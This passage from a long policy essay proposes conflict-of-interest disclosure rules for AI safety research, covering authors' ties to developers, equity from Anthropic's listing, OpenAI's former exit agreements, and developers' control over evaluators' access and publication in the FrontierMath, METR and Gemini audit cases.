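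Longer experience with company support didn't help much either. Authors with ten years of it disclosed it in around 58% of their papers, about six percentage points more than authors with a single year, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also found no clear sign that disclosure had become more common over time.

Ties were concentrated among a small group. Only 21% of the authors had one, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all years of company support. These people publish often in the top journals, and journals also choose them as editors.

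The study identified 80 academics who edited 167 of the manuscripts. Of these editors, 34% had a tie to one of the companies. Editors whose ties fell within the journal's look-back period handled 35% of the papers, and none of the published articles mentioned those ties. The editors may have told the journal privately. More worryingly, 11% of the papers handled by editors with company ties were by the editor's own current or recent co-authors. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties.

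There is less evidence on peer reviewers, because most stay anonymous. Among 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30% had ties recent enough to disclose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues assumed that each paper had two anonymous reviewers, who had ties at the same rate, and so estimate that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie to the companies. This is the least reliable figure in the study, since reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't.

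The other figures probably undercount ties, because public records rarely include consulting, shares, board seats or unrestricted gifts. A similar audit of AI safety research would miss even more, because shares and informal access to models matter a great deal in that field. The study also can't show whether company support makes scientists prominent or whether companies pick scientists who already are.

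### Checking declarations in medicine and in AI

Bak-Coleman and colleagues had to piece together who had paid whom, but in American medicine much of that information is public. Federal law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the payments in a register called Open Payments. Anyone can compare a doctor's entries with the declarations in that doctor's papers, and researchers who have done so have repeatedly found undeclared payments.

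This check works even if the author forgets or conceals a payment, because the company reports it. The register generally doesn't include laboratory scientists without a medical licence or doctors abroad. A mismatch doesn't prove a breach, because the payment may have nothing to do with the paper. Still, an editor can find in minutes what Bak-Coleman and colleagues needed a research project to find. AI developers have no comparable duty to report what they give to researchers.

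No one seems to have published an audit of this kind for AI papers. The nearest thing is Bosten and Kleinberg's study of 58,687 papers on language technology, which found that 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share peaked at 36% in 2022 and was above a third in 2024. It was highest at EMNLP and ACL, two of the field's leading conferences, and much lower at workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg counted every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they used only the affiliations printed on the papers, so their figures can't show how many authors left something out.

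An audit of NeurIPS papers would be fairly easy to start. Someone could take one year's safety papers, compare each funding statement with the authors' public career histories on OpenReview, and then search the developers' lists of grant recipients. This would catch undeclared jobs and some grants but miss shares and most free access to models.

Until somebody does this, the social media figures are the closest available guide, though they may not apply well to AI conferences. Conference authors are younger on average than people who publish in *Nature*, and many work openly for companies, but the conferences' questions are newer and their organisers do less checking. A "no competing interests" statement in an AI safety paper is not strong evidence of independence, but the share of such statements that hide a tie may differ from 42%.

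### Why declarations fall short

Some authors misjudge what counts as a competing interest. *After the Award* (2026), a study of the programs through which AI companies give academics access to their models, discloses that its author has access through one of those programs, then declares no competing financial interest. Both statements can be true if free access isn't a financial interest, but the same access would call for a "Yes" under G.1. The author was right to describe the access, but someone who went only by the heading "competing financial interest" could have left it out.

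*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models against Australian clinical policy, avoids the problem with a specific declaration. It states that the author holds no equity in any company whose model is ranked, and has no consultancy, advisory role or grant from one. The author paid list prices for 25 of the models and used a paid Anthropic subscription for the other three. The paper also declares an interest that no form asks about. The project would continue only if the models failed the test, and the author had raised the pass mark, which made failure more likely.

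Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend this kind of explicit denial and follow their own advice. They declare a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018, conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for, and computing credits that Microsoft gave to a university centre. The grant predates every look-back period in their study.

Other authors forget interests they should declare, because three years of travel, lecture fees and computing credits are hard to reconstruct from memory. Conference rules make this worse by asking for one statement per paper. Each author answers separately on the ICMJE form, but NeurIPS asks whether "any of the authors" had a relevant relationship, so whoever prepares the final version has to ask everyone else about their finances. On a paper with 20 authors, a colleague who doesn't reply may end up with nothing declared.

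Authors who leave out a tie on purpose run little risk of being caught. A program chair with thousands of papers has no register of interests to check them against, and reviewers can't check a statement they never see. The person most likely to notice is a colleague who knows about the tie.

A lot of safety research is published where nobody asks authors to declare competing interests. NeurIPS requires its statement only in the final version of an accepted paper, and it lets authors post a signed preprint before then. Readers may cite the preprint for months before the declaration appears, and the declaration may never appear if the conference rejects the paper. Developers decide whether to include a declaration with research on their own websites.

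## Declaring employment, consulting and equity

A byline doesn't show an author's past jobs, shares or side work for developers. A university author may sit on a developer's advisory board or earn money from red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Since 2023, OpenAI has recruited outside experts for red-teaming through a network that pays members for each project and has them sign confidentiality agreements.

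The ICMJE form has no item for employment. It covers consulting fees and advisory boards, but a red-teamer may not recognise their work in either. Some red-teamers are paid by a contractor the developer has hired, and others win bounties, which are cash prizes for reporting flaws. A form for AI safety should name these arrangements and also cover payments to the author's employer. An evaluator at a firm that sells tests to a developer may never be paid by that developer directly, but their job can depend on the contract.

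ICMJE's usual 36 months is a reasonable limit for past jobs. Someone who left a developer two years ago may still have friends on the team whose model they are testing, or a grudge against the developer. Having no limit would fill declarations with old internships. But the limit should apply only to the job itself. Shares and contractual duties can outlast a job, and an author who still has them should declare them whenever the job ended.

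### How developer equity works

Equity usually starts with a grant, a promise of shares on certain conditions. An option gives the employee the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself, which is worth something even if the price has fallen.

The employee comes to own the grant in steps, a process called vesting, often over four years. Someone with 20,000 units who leaves after three years would keep 15,000 and lose the other 5,000. Vested equity gives an author an interest in the company's value. Unvested equity also gives them an interest in keeping the job, because they would lose it if dismissed.

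The names of these rights vary. Until OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its employees mostly held "profit participation units", which entitled them to a share of future profits. The ICMJE form has an item for "stock or stock options", to which an OpenAI employee could truthfully have answered "None". An adapted item should therefore cover any right whose value rises and falls with the company's.

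An employee's equity can be worth millions of dollars. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports from the company's amended securities filing that employees held about 1.8 billion options, at an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83, so an option with the average purchase price was worth about $80. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined value at $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, or about $44 million each.

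That average is misleading because early employees hold far more than recent ones. Cameron cites estimates by the website Hill.com that 600 early employees had more than $100 million each, up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, and nearly everyone had at least $1 million. These figures come from a model, not records of individual holdings. Still, someone reading a paper by an Anthropic employee can reasonably assume that the employee has a seven-figure stake in the company.

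Employees of a private company may hold valuable shares but can usually sell them only when the company allows it. AI developers sometimes organise a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

Shares listed on a stock exchange have a public price, but their holders can't always sell them right away. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, and trading on Nasdaq began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Most holders had agreed to a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the seven founders, though either period can end sooner, after certain quarterly results.

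The lock-up ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule from the prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors. On the first trading day, current and former employees and consultants, along with officers and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares. Four more batches of 303 to 353 million shares each follow between December 15 and February 2, and another 1.7 billion shares become eligible for sale after the annual results. The first group includes consultants, which shows that consulting for a developer can bring equity as well as fees.

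Many Anthropic employees will have to wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). So an Anthropic author who submits a paper in January may be unable to get rid of the competing interest. A conference that required authors to sell their shares first would in effect ban those who can't sell yet.

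Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before it lists its shares, describes a Class E stock for employees other than the founders. Its holders can vote on a few limited matters but have no economic rights. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that employees lose this stock if they join a competitor. An equity item on the disclosure form can leave out Class E stock because its holders gain nothing from a higher share price.

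### Shares pledged to charity

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, according to Canelakes. The company matches shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one, and those pledged by newer employees one to one. The founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, but these promises are not legally binding, and the securities filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

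Shares that an author has pledged to donate still need to be declared if the pledge is revocable, because the author still owns them. A completed gift is different, because the author can't get the money back. However, many donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants to charities, and they may still care a great deal what the shares in it are worth.

Matching can even increase an author's interest in the share price. Suppose an employee with 20,000 shares pledges half of them and gets the three-for-one match. The employee keeps 10,000 shares, and the charities they chose stand to receive 40,000. If the price falls by $10, the employee loses $100,000 and the charities lose $400,000. An employee who cares more about the charities' work than about personal wealth might mind the charities' loss more. A declaration should therefore list pledged shares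 separately instead of assuming that the pledge removes the competing interest.

### What a price change means for an author

Suppose an author holds 20,000 vested shares in a developer, each worth $250, for a total of $5 million. If the share price changes by 0.1%, the value of the holding changes by $5,000, about as much as a typical speaker's fee. If the price changes by 10%, the value changes by $500,000.

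The ICMJE form gives a speaker's fee and a shareholding one line each, with no amounts. An author who was paid for a single lecture by a developer would therefore look much like an author who owns shares in the developer worth a thousand times that fee.

Real prices move much more than that. According to Canelakes, Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.91 on the second. Someone with 20,000 shares would have lost about $165,000 between the two closes.

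It doesn't follow that an author could earn such sums by shading a result. Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day, so a paper would have to change investors' estimate of the company's value by more than $1 billion to move the price by 0.1%. Very few safety papers could do that. If our author thinks there is a 1% chance that an unfavourable result will lower the price by 1%, the expected loss on $5 million of shares is only $500.

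The calculation changes for work that can affect a release. Suppose the author is running the final safety tests on the company's next flagship model, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a bad result will delay the launch and cut the share price by 5%. The expected loss is now $25,000. Equity is probably a much bigger problem in a system card than in a conference paper on an old model, even though the conference is more likely to ask about it. Equity can also influence people who never do this arithmetic. An employee whose savings are mostly in one company may find it easier to believe that its models are safe.

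The significance of an author's shares depends largely on which company issued them. An author with Anthropic shares who tests an OpenAI model might gain from a bad result, so an item limited to the tested model's maker would miss this interest. Google DeepMind employees typically receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's share price also depends on advertising and cloud computing, so one Gemini evaluation will affect it less than a similar result would affect the share price of a company that sells little besides AI. Alphabet has also invested in Anthropic, so its shares give these employees a small interest in Claude too.

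### How medicine handles amounts

A 2011 US Public Health Service rule, which covers research funded by the National Institutes of Health, requires scientists to tell their universities about financial interests above $5,000 that relate to their professional duties. For a listed company, the threshold applies to the past 12 months' payments plus the current value of their shares. For an unlisted company, they must report any equity, because its value is uncertain.

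Researchers can therefore have less to report after a company lists its shares. Before November 19, 2026, a scientist under this rule who owned one Anthropic share would have had to report it if it related to their work. At the offer price of $83, a scientist with no other income from the company now passes the threshold only with 61 or more shares.

Another reason the rule is a poor model for AI developers is that it exempts salary from the researcher's own institution and, if that institution is a company, shares in it. Those exemptions make sense when the purpose is to tell an employer about outside interests. But a conference that copied the definition would exempt an Anthropic employee's Anthropic shares, which readers need to know about.

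If a university decides that an interest is a conflict, it has to make the amount available to the public, but it may give a band instead of an exact figure. The lowest band is $0 to $4,999, and bands above $100,000 are $50,000 wide. For the author with $5 million of shares, a band that narrow would reveal nearly as much as an exact figure. The Open Payments register publishes exact dollar amounts, which is easier for payments than for shares because a past payment doesn't change in value.

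### Choosing the level of detail

A yes-or-no question about equity is quick to answer and hard to get wrong. It works well for people at frontier developers declaring equity in their current employer, since almost all of them will answer "yes" and readers can guess roughly how much they hold. It works badly for everyone else, because a professor who bought ten Alphabet shares would give the same answer as one who left OpenAI with $8 million of equity.

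Exact sums would distinguish large holdings from small ones, but they would be out of date by the time the paper appeared. Colleagues could work out each other's pay, and anyone on the internet could look up who had become rich. An author at a private company might have no reliable figure to give. Readers would gain little, because they are unlikely to read a paper differently on learning that its author held $5.2 million rather than $4.7 million.

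The best measure of how much a holding matters to its owner is its share of their wealth. A $50,000 stake is 1% of the wealth of someone with $5 million and more than 80% of the wealth of a recent graduate with $60,000. But to report this share, authors would have to value their house, savings and debts. No editor could check the answer, and many people would refuse to give it. An author who wants to disclose that most of their savings are in one company can do so in a comment.

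Broad bands are the best compromise. Four would be enough: up to $5,000, $5,000 to $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, and more than $1 million. The bottom band ends at the American threshold, so holdings below it would be declared as small rather than left out. The top band would include nearly all Anthropic employees, if the Hill.com estimates are right, but adding a higher one would mostly rank rich people against each other. Price swings would also move authors between broad bands less often. The author with $5 million would still be in the top band after a fall of 75%.

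Authors need a common way of valuing their equity. For listed shares, they can use the closing price on the day of submission. For unlisted shares, they can use the price in the latest funding round or tender offer. Options count as the share price minus the purchase price, a value that can change by a much larger percentage than the share price. An option to buy at $60 is worth $23 when the share price is $83, but if the share price falls 10%, the option loses more than a third of its value, falling to $14.70. Unvested grants should count at full value, since the author expects to receive them.

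Diversified funds are best left out if the author doesn't choose the investments. Almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Microsoft and Alphabet, and declaring these holdings would make the ties that matter harder to notice. The Public Health Service rule makes the same exception.

Listing every holding would also take up a lot of space on a paper with 40 authors. A pooled statement, such as "some authors hold equity in Anthropic", is shorter, but readers can't tell whether it applies to the person who designed the tests or to someone who proofread the appendix. A better rule would pool only current employees of the same developer, whose employer readers can already see, and state how many of them hold equity. Everyone else would be listed by name, with the band their holding falls in. Each author should still answer the questions individually, as on the ICMJE form.

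This gives the most privacy to the people with the most equity, which may seem unfair to an academic with a small holding. The justification is that readers would not otherwise know about the academic's financial tie. An editor who finds that unconvincing could also publish the equity bands of the first and last authors, wherever they work.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity can also give a company power over what former employees say. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing their vested equity. The agreement also barred signatories from mentioning that it existed.

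Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of the family's net worth. Piper later described company documents that also let OpenAI keep former employees out of tender offers. Since OpenAI's shares had no public market, a former employee who was kept out could have been unable to sell their equity.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had made the same promise to them. That June, it said current and former employees could take part in tender offers on equal terms.

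Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company was removing them from its standard agreements, and that people who had signed one were free to say so. Anthropic employees who join a rival lose their Class E stock, but this rule is much milder than OpenAI's old terms because they lose votes and no money.

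Since January 2026, a California statute has barred frontier developers from using contracts to stop staff who work on critical safety incidents from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. It also protects reports to managers, but it gives little help to a former employee who wants to publish a critical paper.

For a journal or conference, the main problem with OpenAI's old agreement was that an honest answer to the usual questions would have misled readers. A former employee could have declared their OpenAI shares without mentioning that they had promised not to criticise the company and could lose the shares if they did. Readers would have had reason to trust a favourable paper from that author much more than it deserved. So the form should ask whether any agreement restricts what the author may say, and whether the company can cancel the equity or block its sale. Some authors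 may not be allowed to answer, and the form should let them say so.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Disclosure leaves the evaluator's incentive in place. A 2024 LessWrong post, *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, proposes to remove part of it by paying evaluators entirely in cash. Nearly everyone at an AI company who decides whether a model is safe to release owns equity in the company. That equity will probably lose value if the company stops releasing models, so the people whose job is to raise the alarm could lose a great deal of money by doing it.

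The most interesting objection, from a commenter who supports the proposal, is that equity can make a warning more convincing. If an evaluator with $5 million in shares recommends delaying a launch, colleagues can see that the evaluator could lose money from the delay. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone they see as one of their own, and a separate pay scheme could mark evaluators as outsiders.

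Another commenter replied that a company should act on the estimate of risk, however loyal or self-sacrificing the evaluator seems, and that a company that needs such signals already has a broken system for managing risk. The first commenter agreed in principle but didn't expect companies to have a working system. Both points are fair, but the costly-signal argument helps only when the evaluator gives the warning, and the main worry about equity is that evaluators will talk themselves out of giving one. Outsiders also can't see what a warning costs the evaluator unless someone discloses the holding.

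Cost is a weaker objection. One participant estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of a thousand employees would cost about $600 million a year. But few employees evaluate risks. Replacing the equity of a team of 50 would cost about $30 million a year at the same rate, while Anthropic's share sale brought in about $79 billion before fees.

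Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Executives who make the final decision have more influence than the people who run the tests, and they usually own far more equity. One commenter would have preferred that no technical or policy staff hold ordinary equity, but thought this might cost too much. A narrow definition is cheaper, but it makes moving between evaluation and other work harder. People who move into evaluation would also still hold equity from earlier jobs at the company, which a lock-up may prevent them from selling.

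One alternative raised in the discussion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, built AI that was safe and hugely beneficial. Someone would have to judge when that had happened, perhaps decades later. The other was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then award them a huge prize. Someone pointed out in reply that only people with other income could afford to take such a job, and that anyone who offered them money in the meantime would gain influence over them.

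Paying cash instead of equity looks worthwhile for a small group of evaluators with a formal say over releases. Anthropic already accepts the principle for the trust that elects most of its directors, whose trustees it describes in its securities filing as "financially disinterested". Evaluators paid in cash could truthfully declare that they hold no equity in the company whose model they tested, and readers should give that some weight. They would still not be independent, because the developer would pay their salary and could fire them.

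### Recommended wording

The four questions below would replace ICMJE's items on consulting fees and stock, and would also cover employment and restrictive agreements. The advisory-board item could stay for boards outside AI. "AI company" means any company that develops or sells general-purpose AI models, or owns a substantial stake in one that does. Each author answers all four questions, and may answer "None" to the first three.

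> **Employment.** List every AI company that employed you in the 36 months before you submitted or first posted this work, whichever came earlier, with start and end dates. Include your current employer, even if it appears in the byline. **Consulting and other work.** List any work, paid or unpaid, that you did for an AI company in the same period as a consultant, adviser, red-teamer, evaluator or contractor, including bounties and work arranged through another firm. State whether the payment went to you or to your employer, and list any contracts your employer has with an AI company for similar work. **Equity.** Name every AI company in which you hold, or have been promised, shares, options, stock units or any other right whose value follows the company's value. For each, choose a band: up to $5,000; over $5,000 and up to $100,000; over $100,000 and up to $1 million; over $1 million. Include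 unvested equity, and shares you have pledged to charity but still own, and say if you have pledged any. Leave out diversified funds whose investments you do not choose. **Restrictive agreements.** Does any agreement limit your freedom to criticise an AI company, or allow the company to cancel your equity or prevent you from selling it? Answer "Yes", "No" or "I am not free to answer". Ordinary vesting conditions and lock-ups after a stock exchange listing do not count.

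For a former employee, the published statement might read: "A. Author worked at Company X until March 2026, holds equity in it worth more than $1 million, and has no agreement that limits criticism of the company or puts the equity at risk." For a group of current employees, it might read: "Of the 25 authors employed by Company X, 24 hold equity in it."

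## Declaring model access, computing support and the developer's say over publication

A developer can have a lot of power over a study without paying its authors anything. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took no money from Anthropic for its study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's staff would have had almost nothing to report under the financial items of the ICMJE form. Yet Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the text, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

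Payment may bias an author's judgment, but a developer's control over access and publication affects what evidence the author sees and how much of it reaches readers. The developer also holds the results of its own tests, and even an honest author can't account for a failed test that the company never mentioned.

Suppose a new safeguard does nothing, and its developer tests it in 20 separate experiments, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one will show a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the developer publishes only that experiment, the paper can reach the wrong conclusion even though every number in it is correct. Disclosing the authors' salaries and shares wouldn't reveal the other 19 experiments.

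Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, suspect that social media companies select results in this way. In one of their examples, Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts at once. Hate speech had surged during the protests of 2020 and then declined on all platforms, so almost any measure introduced at the peak would have looked effective. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published study of a Facebook measure that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had already tried other measures without success. Announcing a study's design in advance, a common safeguard in medicine, helps less here, because a company can try out designs in private and announce the one that worked.

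### Credits, early access and staff time

Credits for computing or API queries are the easiest in-kind support to declare because they have a list price. An author who used $5,000 of free credits received about as much help as one who got a $5,000 grant for the same purpose.

The end date is often harder to state. *After the Award* covers ten academic access programmes, six of them run by frontier developers. The programmes provide credits, computing time or seats (user accounts on a paid plan), and six of the ten don't say how long access lasts. Authors in such a programme have a reason to stay on good terms with the provider for as long as they want access. A declaration should give the amount and the end date, or say that no end date exists.

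Early access to a model is not for sale, so it has no list price. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI named the outside testers that had received early versions of its o3 model, including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. OpenAI said it reports such testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it chooses which outside results appear in the document that most readers will see.

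Evaluators have to ask a closed model's developer for access if they want to test it before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. It produced the other three alone, and those cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

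A developer can refuse to give evaluators access to its model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A refusal like this produces no paper and so no declaration, but other evaluators will notice it.

Staff help is the hardest to measure. A company engineer might spend an afternoon repairing a test script or suggest the experiment that becomes the paper's main result. Counting hours would make these look alike, so authors should describe what the company's staff did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* does this in a note explaining that an Anthropic employee initiated one of the exercises whose findings the report uses.

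### Contract terms

In-kind support, such as model access or computing, gives a company influence because the author may want more of it. A contract can also give the company power over the paper, regardless of what the author wants.

Pre-publication review is a developer's right to see, delay, redact or block a text before it appears. A contract can grant any of these powers without the others, and they differ greatly in strength. A developer that may only see the draft can point out errors, but the author doesn't have to act on its comments. A 30-day delay may do no harm, but after six months the developer may have replaced the model studied.

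A confidentiality clause forbids the author to reveal certain facts, which may include the contract itself. METR's policy sorts information into six levels of secrecy and covers funding and relationships with developers (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know which company's unreleased model METR is testing. One of those researchers who submitted an unrelated paper to a conference could be unable to name a developer they were currently working with. Questions about access therefore need the same "I am not free to answer" option as the question about restrictive agreements.

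Evaluators can negotiate more control over publication. METR says some companies used to require it to submit certain reports for approval, which amounted to a veto. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies agreed to have no right to approve the text. They received a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written original problems for it, and the best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

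Most people learned from a LessWrong post in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and answers. Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, asked six of the mathematicians, who said they hadn't known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of them weren't sure they would have contributed if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's funding and access until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had made only an oral promise not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

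Later that month, Epoch published the main terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch would withhold the answers to about 50. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI may have let its version compute for longer, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

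Withholding some problems allows a more direct check for memorisation, because a model that has memorised answers should do better on the problems its developer has seen. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, OpenAI had access to 28 problems and Epoch withheld 20. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 (18%) and ten of the 20 (50%), the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Epoch had also begun to state OpenAI's access when it reported results, and both practices are worth copying.

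The ICMJE form would have revealed OpenAI's funding under item 1, provided the contract let the authors answer. A conference with a firm disclosure rule would also have given Epoch an argument in the negotiation that Besiroglu regretted. But neither the form nor ICMJE's rule on data access would have told readers about the larger problem, which was that OpenAI had most of the data. The rule is meant for authors whose sponsor keeps data from them, and Epoch had all of it. For a benchmark, the form should ask whether the maker of any tested model had seen the questions or answers.

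### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, held about 15 interviews, and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also supplied free tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use, and METR used most of them for data analysis.

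During the study, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish, so an editor can't assume that two papers about Claude were written on the same terms.

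Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Philanthropists fund METR, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. But the team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers, which makes operational independence harder to claim.

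METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Readers can see part of the basis for this estimate. On Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

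METR's contract let it reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR did both, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent deletion. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same documents might have arrived at a different figure, and outsiders can't find out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that a field can't develop safety standards while it relies on judgments nobody else can inspect. Accountants can publish a short verdict on a company's books because they share settled methods for reaching it. Cotra points out that no such methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control.

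In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee.

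Byrne's distinction would be useful to journals. An editor could accept redactions if a reviewer with no ties to the developer read the redacted evidence in confidence and told readers whether it supports the conclusion.

METR has already had this kind of access to Anthropic's reports. For a review from October 2025, it read both the redacted and the full drafts of a risk report and commented on the redactions. For a later one, it had seen five passages that the public version left out. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows why such access is useful. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.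 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public sentence may have been true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to that threshold.

### Whether dependence softens an evaluator

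METR relies on Anthropic for access but has still criticised it. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests.

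METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says this need led it to object to relatively few redactions and to let each company leave the project silently at any point before approving the release of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

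METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim that the evidence can't support is ordinary good practice. But "not particularly relevant" is a judgment, and METR made it while hoping to be invited back. One reader commented that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably truer a year ago, before developers publicly pledged to work with outside evaluators. But a company can keep that pledge and still choose an evaluator who is easier to work with.

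### OpenAI's assessors and an unpublished audit of Gemini

OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models before release since GPT-4. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and Transluce and Goodfire build tools for examining how models work. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

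A developer's right to ask for a delay in publication is weaker than a right to impose one, but an assessor who hopes to renew the agreement may find it hard to refuse. The length of the delay matters most. ICMJE's limit of 30 to 60 days would suit an AI journal too, with a longer limit for security flaws that the developer is still fixing.

Each assessor also works within an agreed scope. Scope can restrict a study more than redaction does, because questions the assessor was not allowed to investigate produce no findings to redact. An author whose contract covers only cyberattack tests should say so, or readers may assume that the author also looked for deception and found none.

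In a recent audit of Google's Gemini, the auditor had full control of the test, but no safety score was published. AVERI, an institute that develops audits of AI companies, wanted to use secret prompts without showing them to Google, and Google didn't want to hand over the model's weights. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the solution. Both sides approved the code, and a hardware check confirmed that the approved code was running before the encrypted prompts and weights were sent to a protected part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results, and it then gave Google a confidential report. The method solves FrontierMath's problem because the developer never sees the questions, but it doesn't settle who may publish the results.

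### Research that companies kept back

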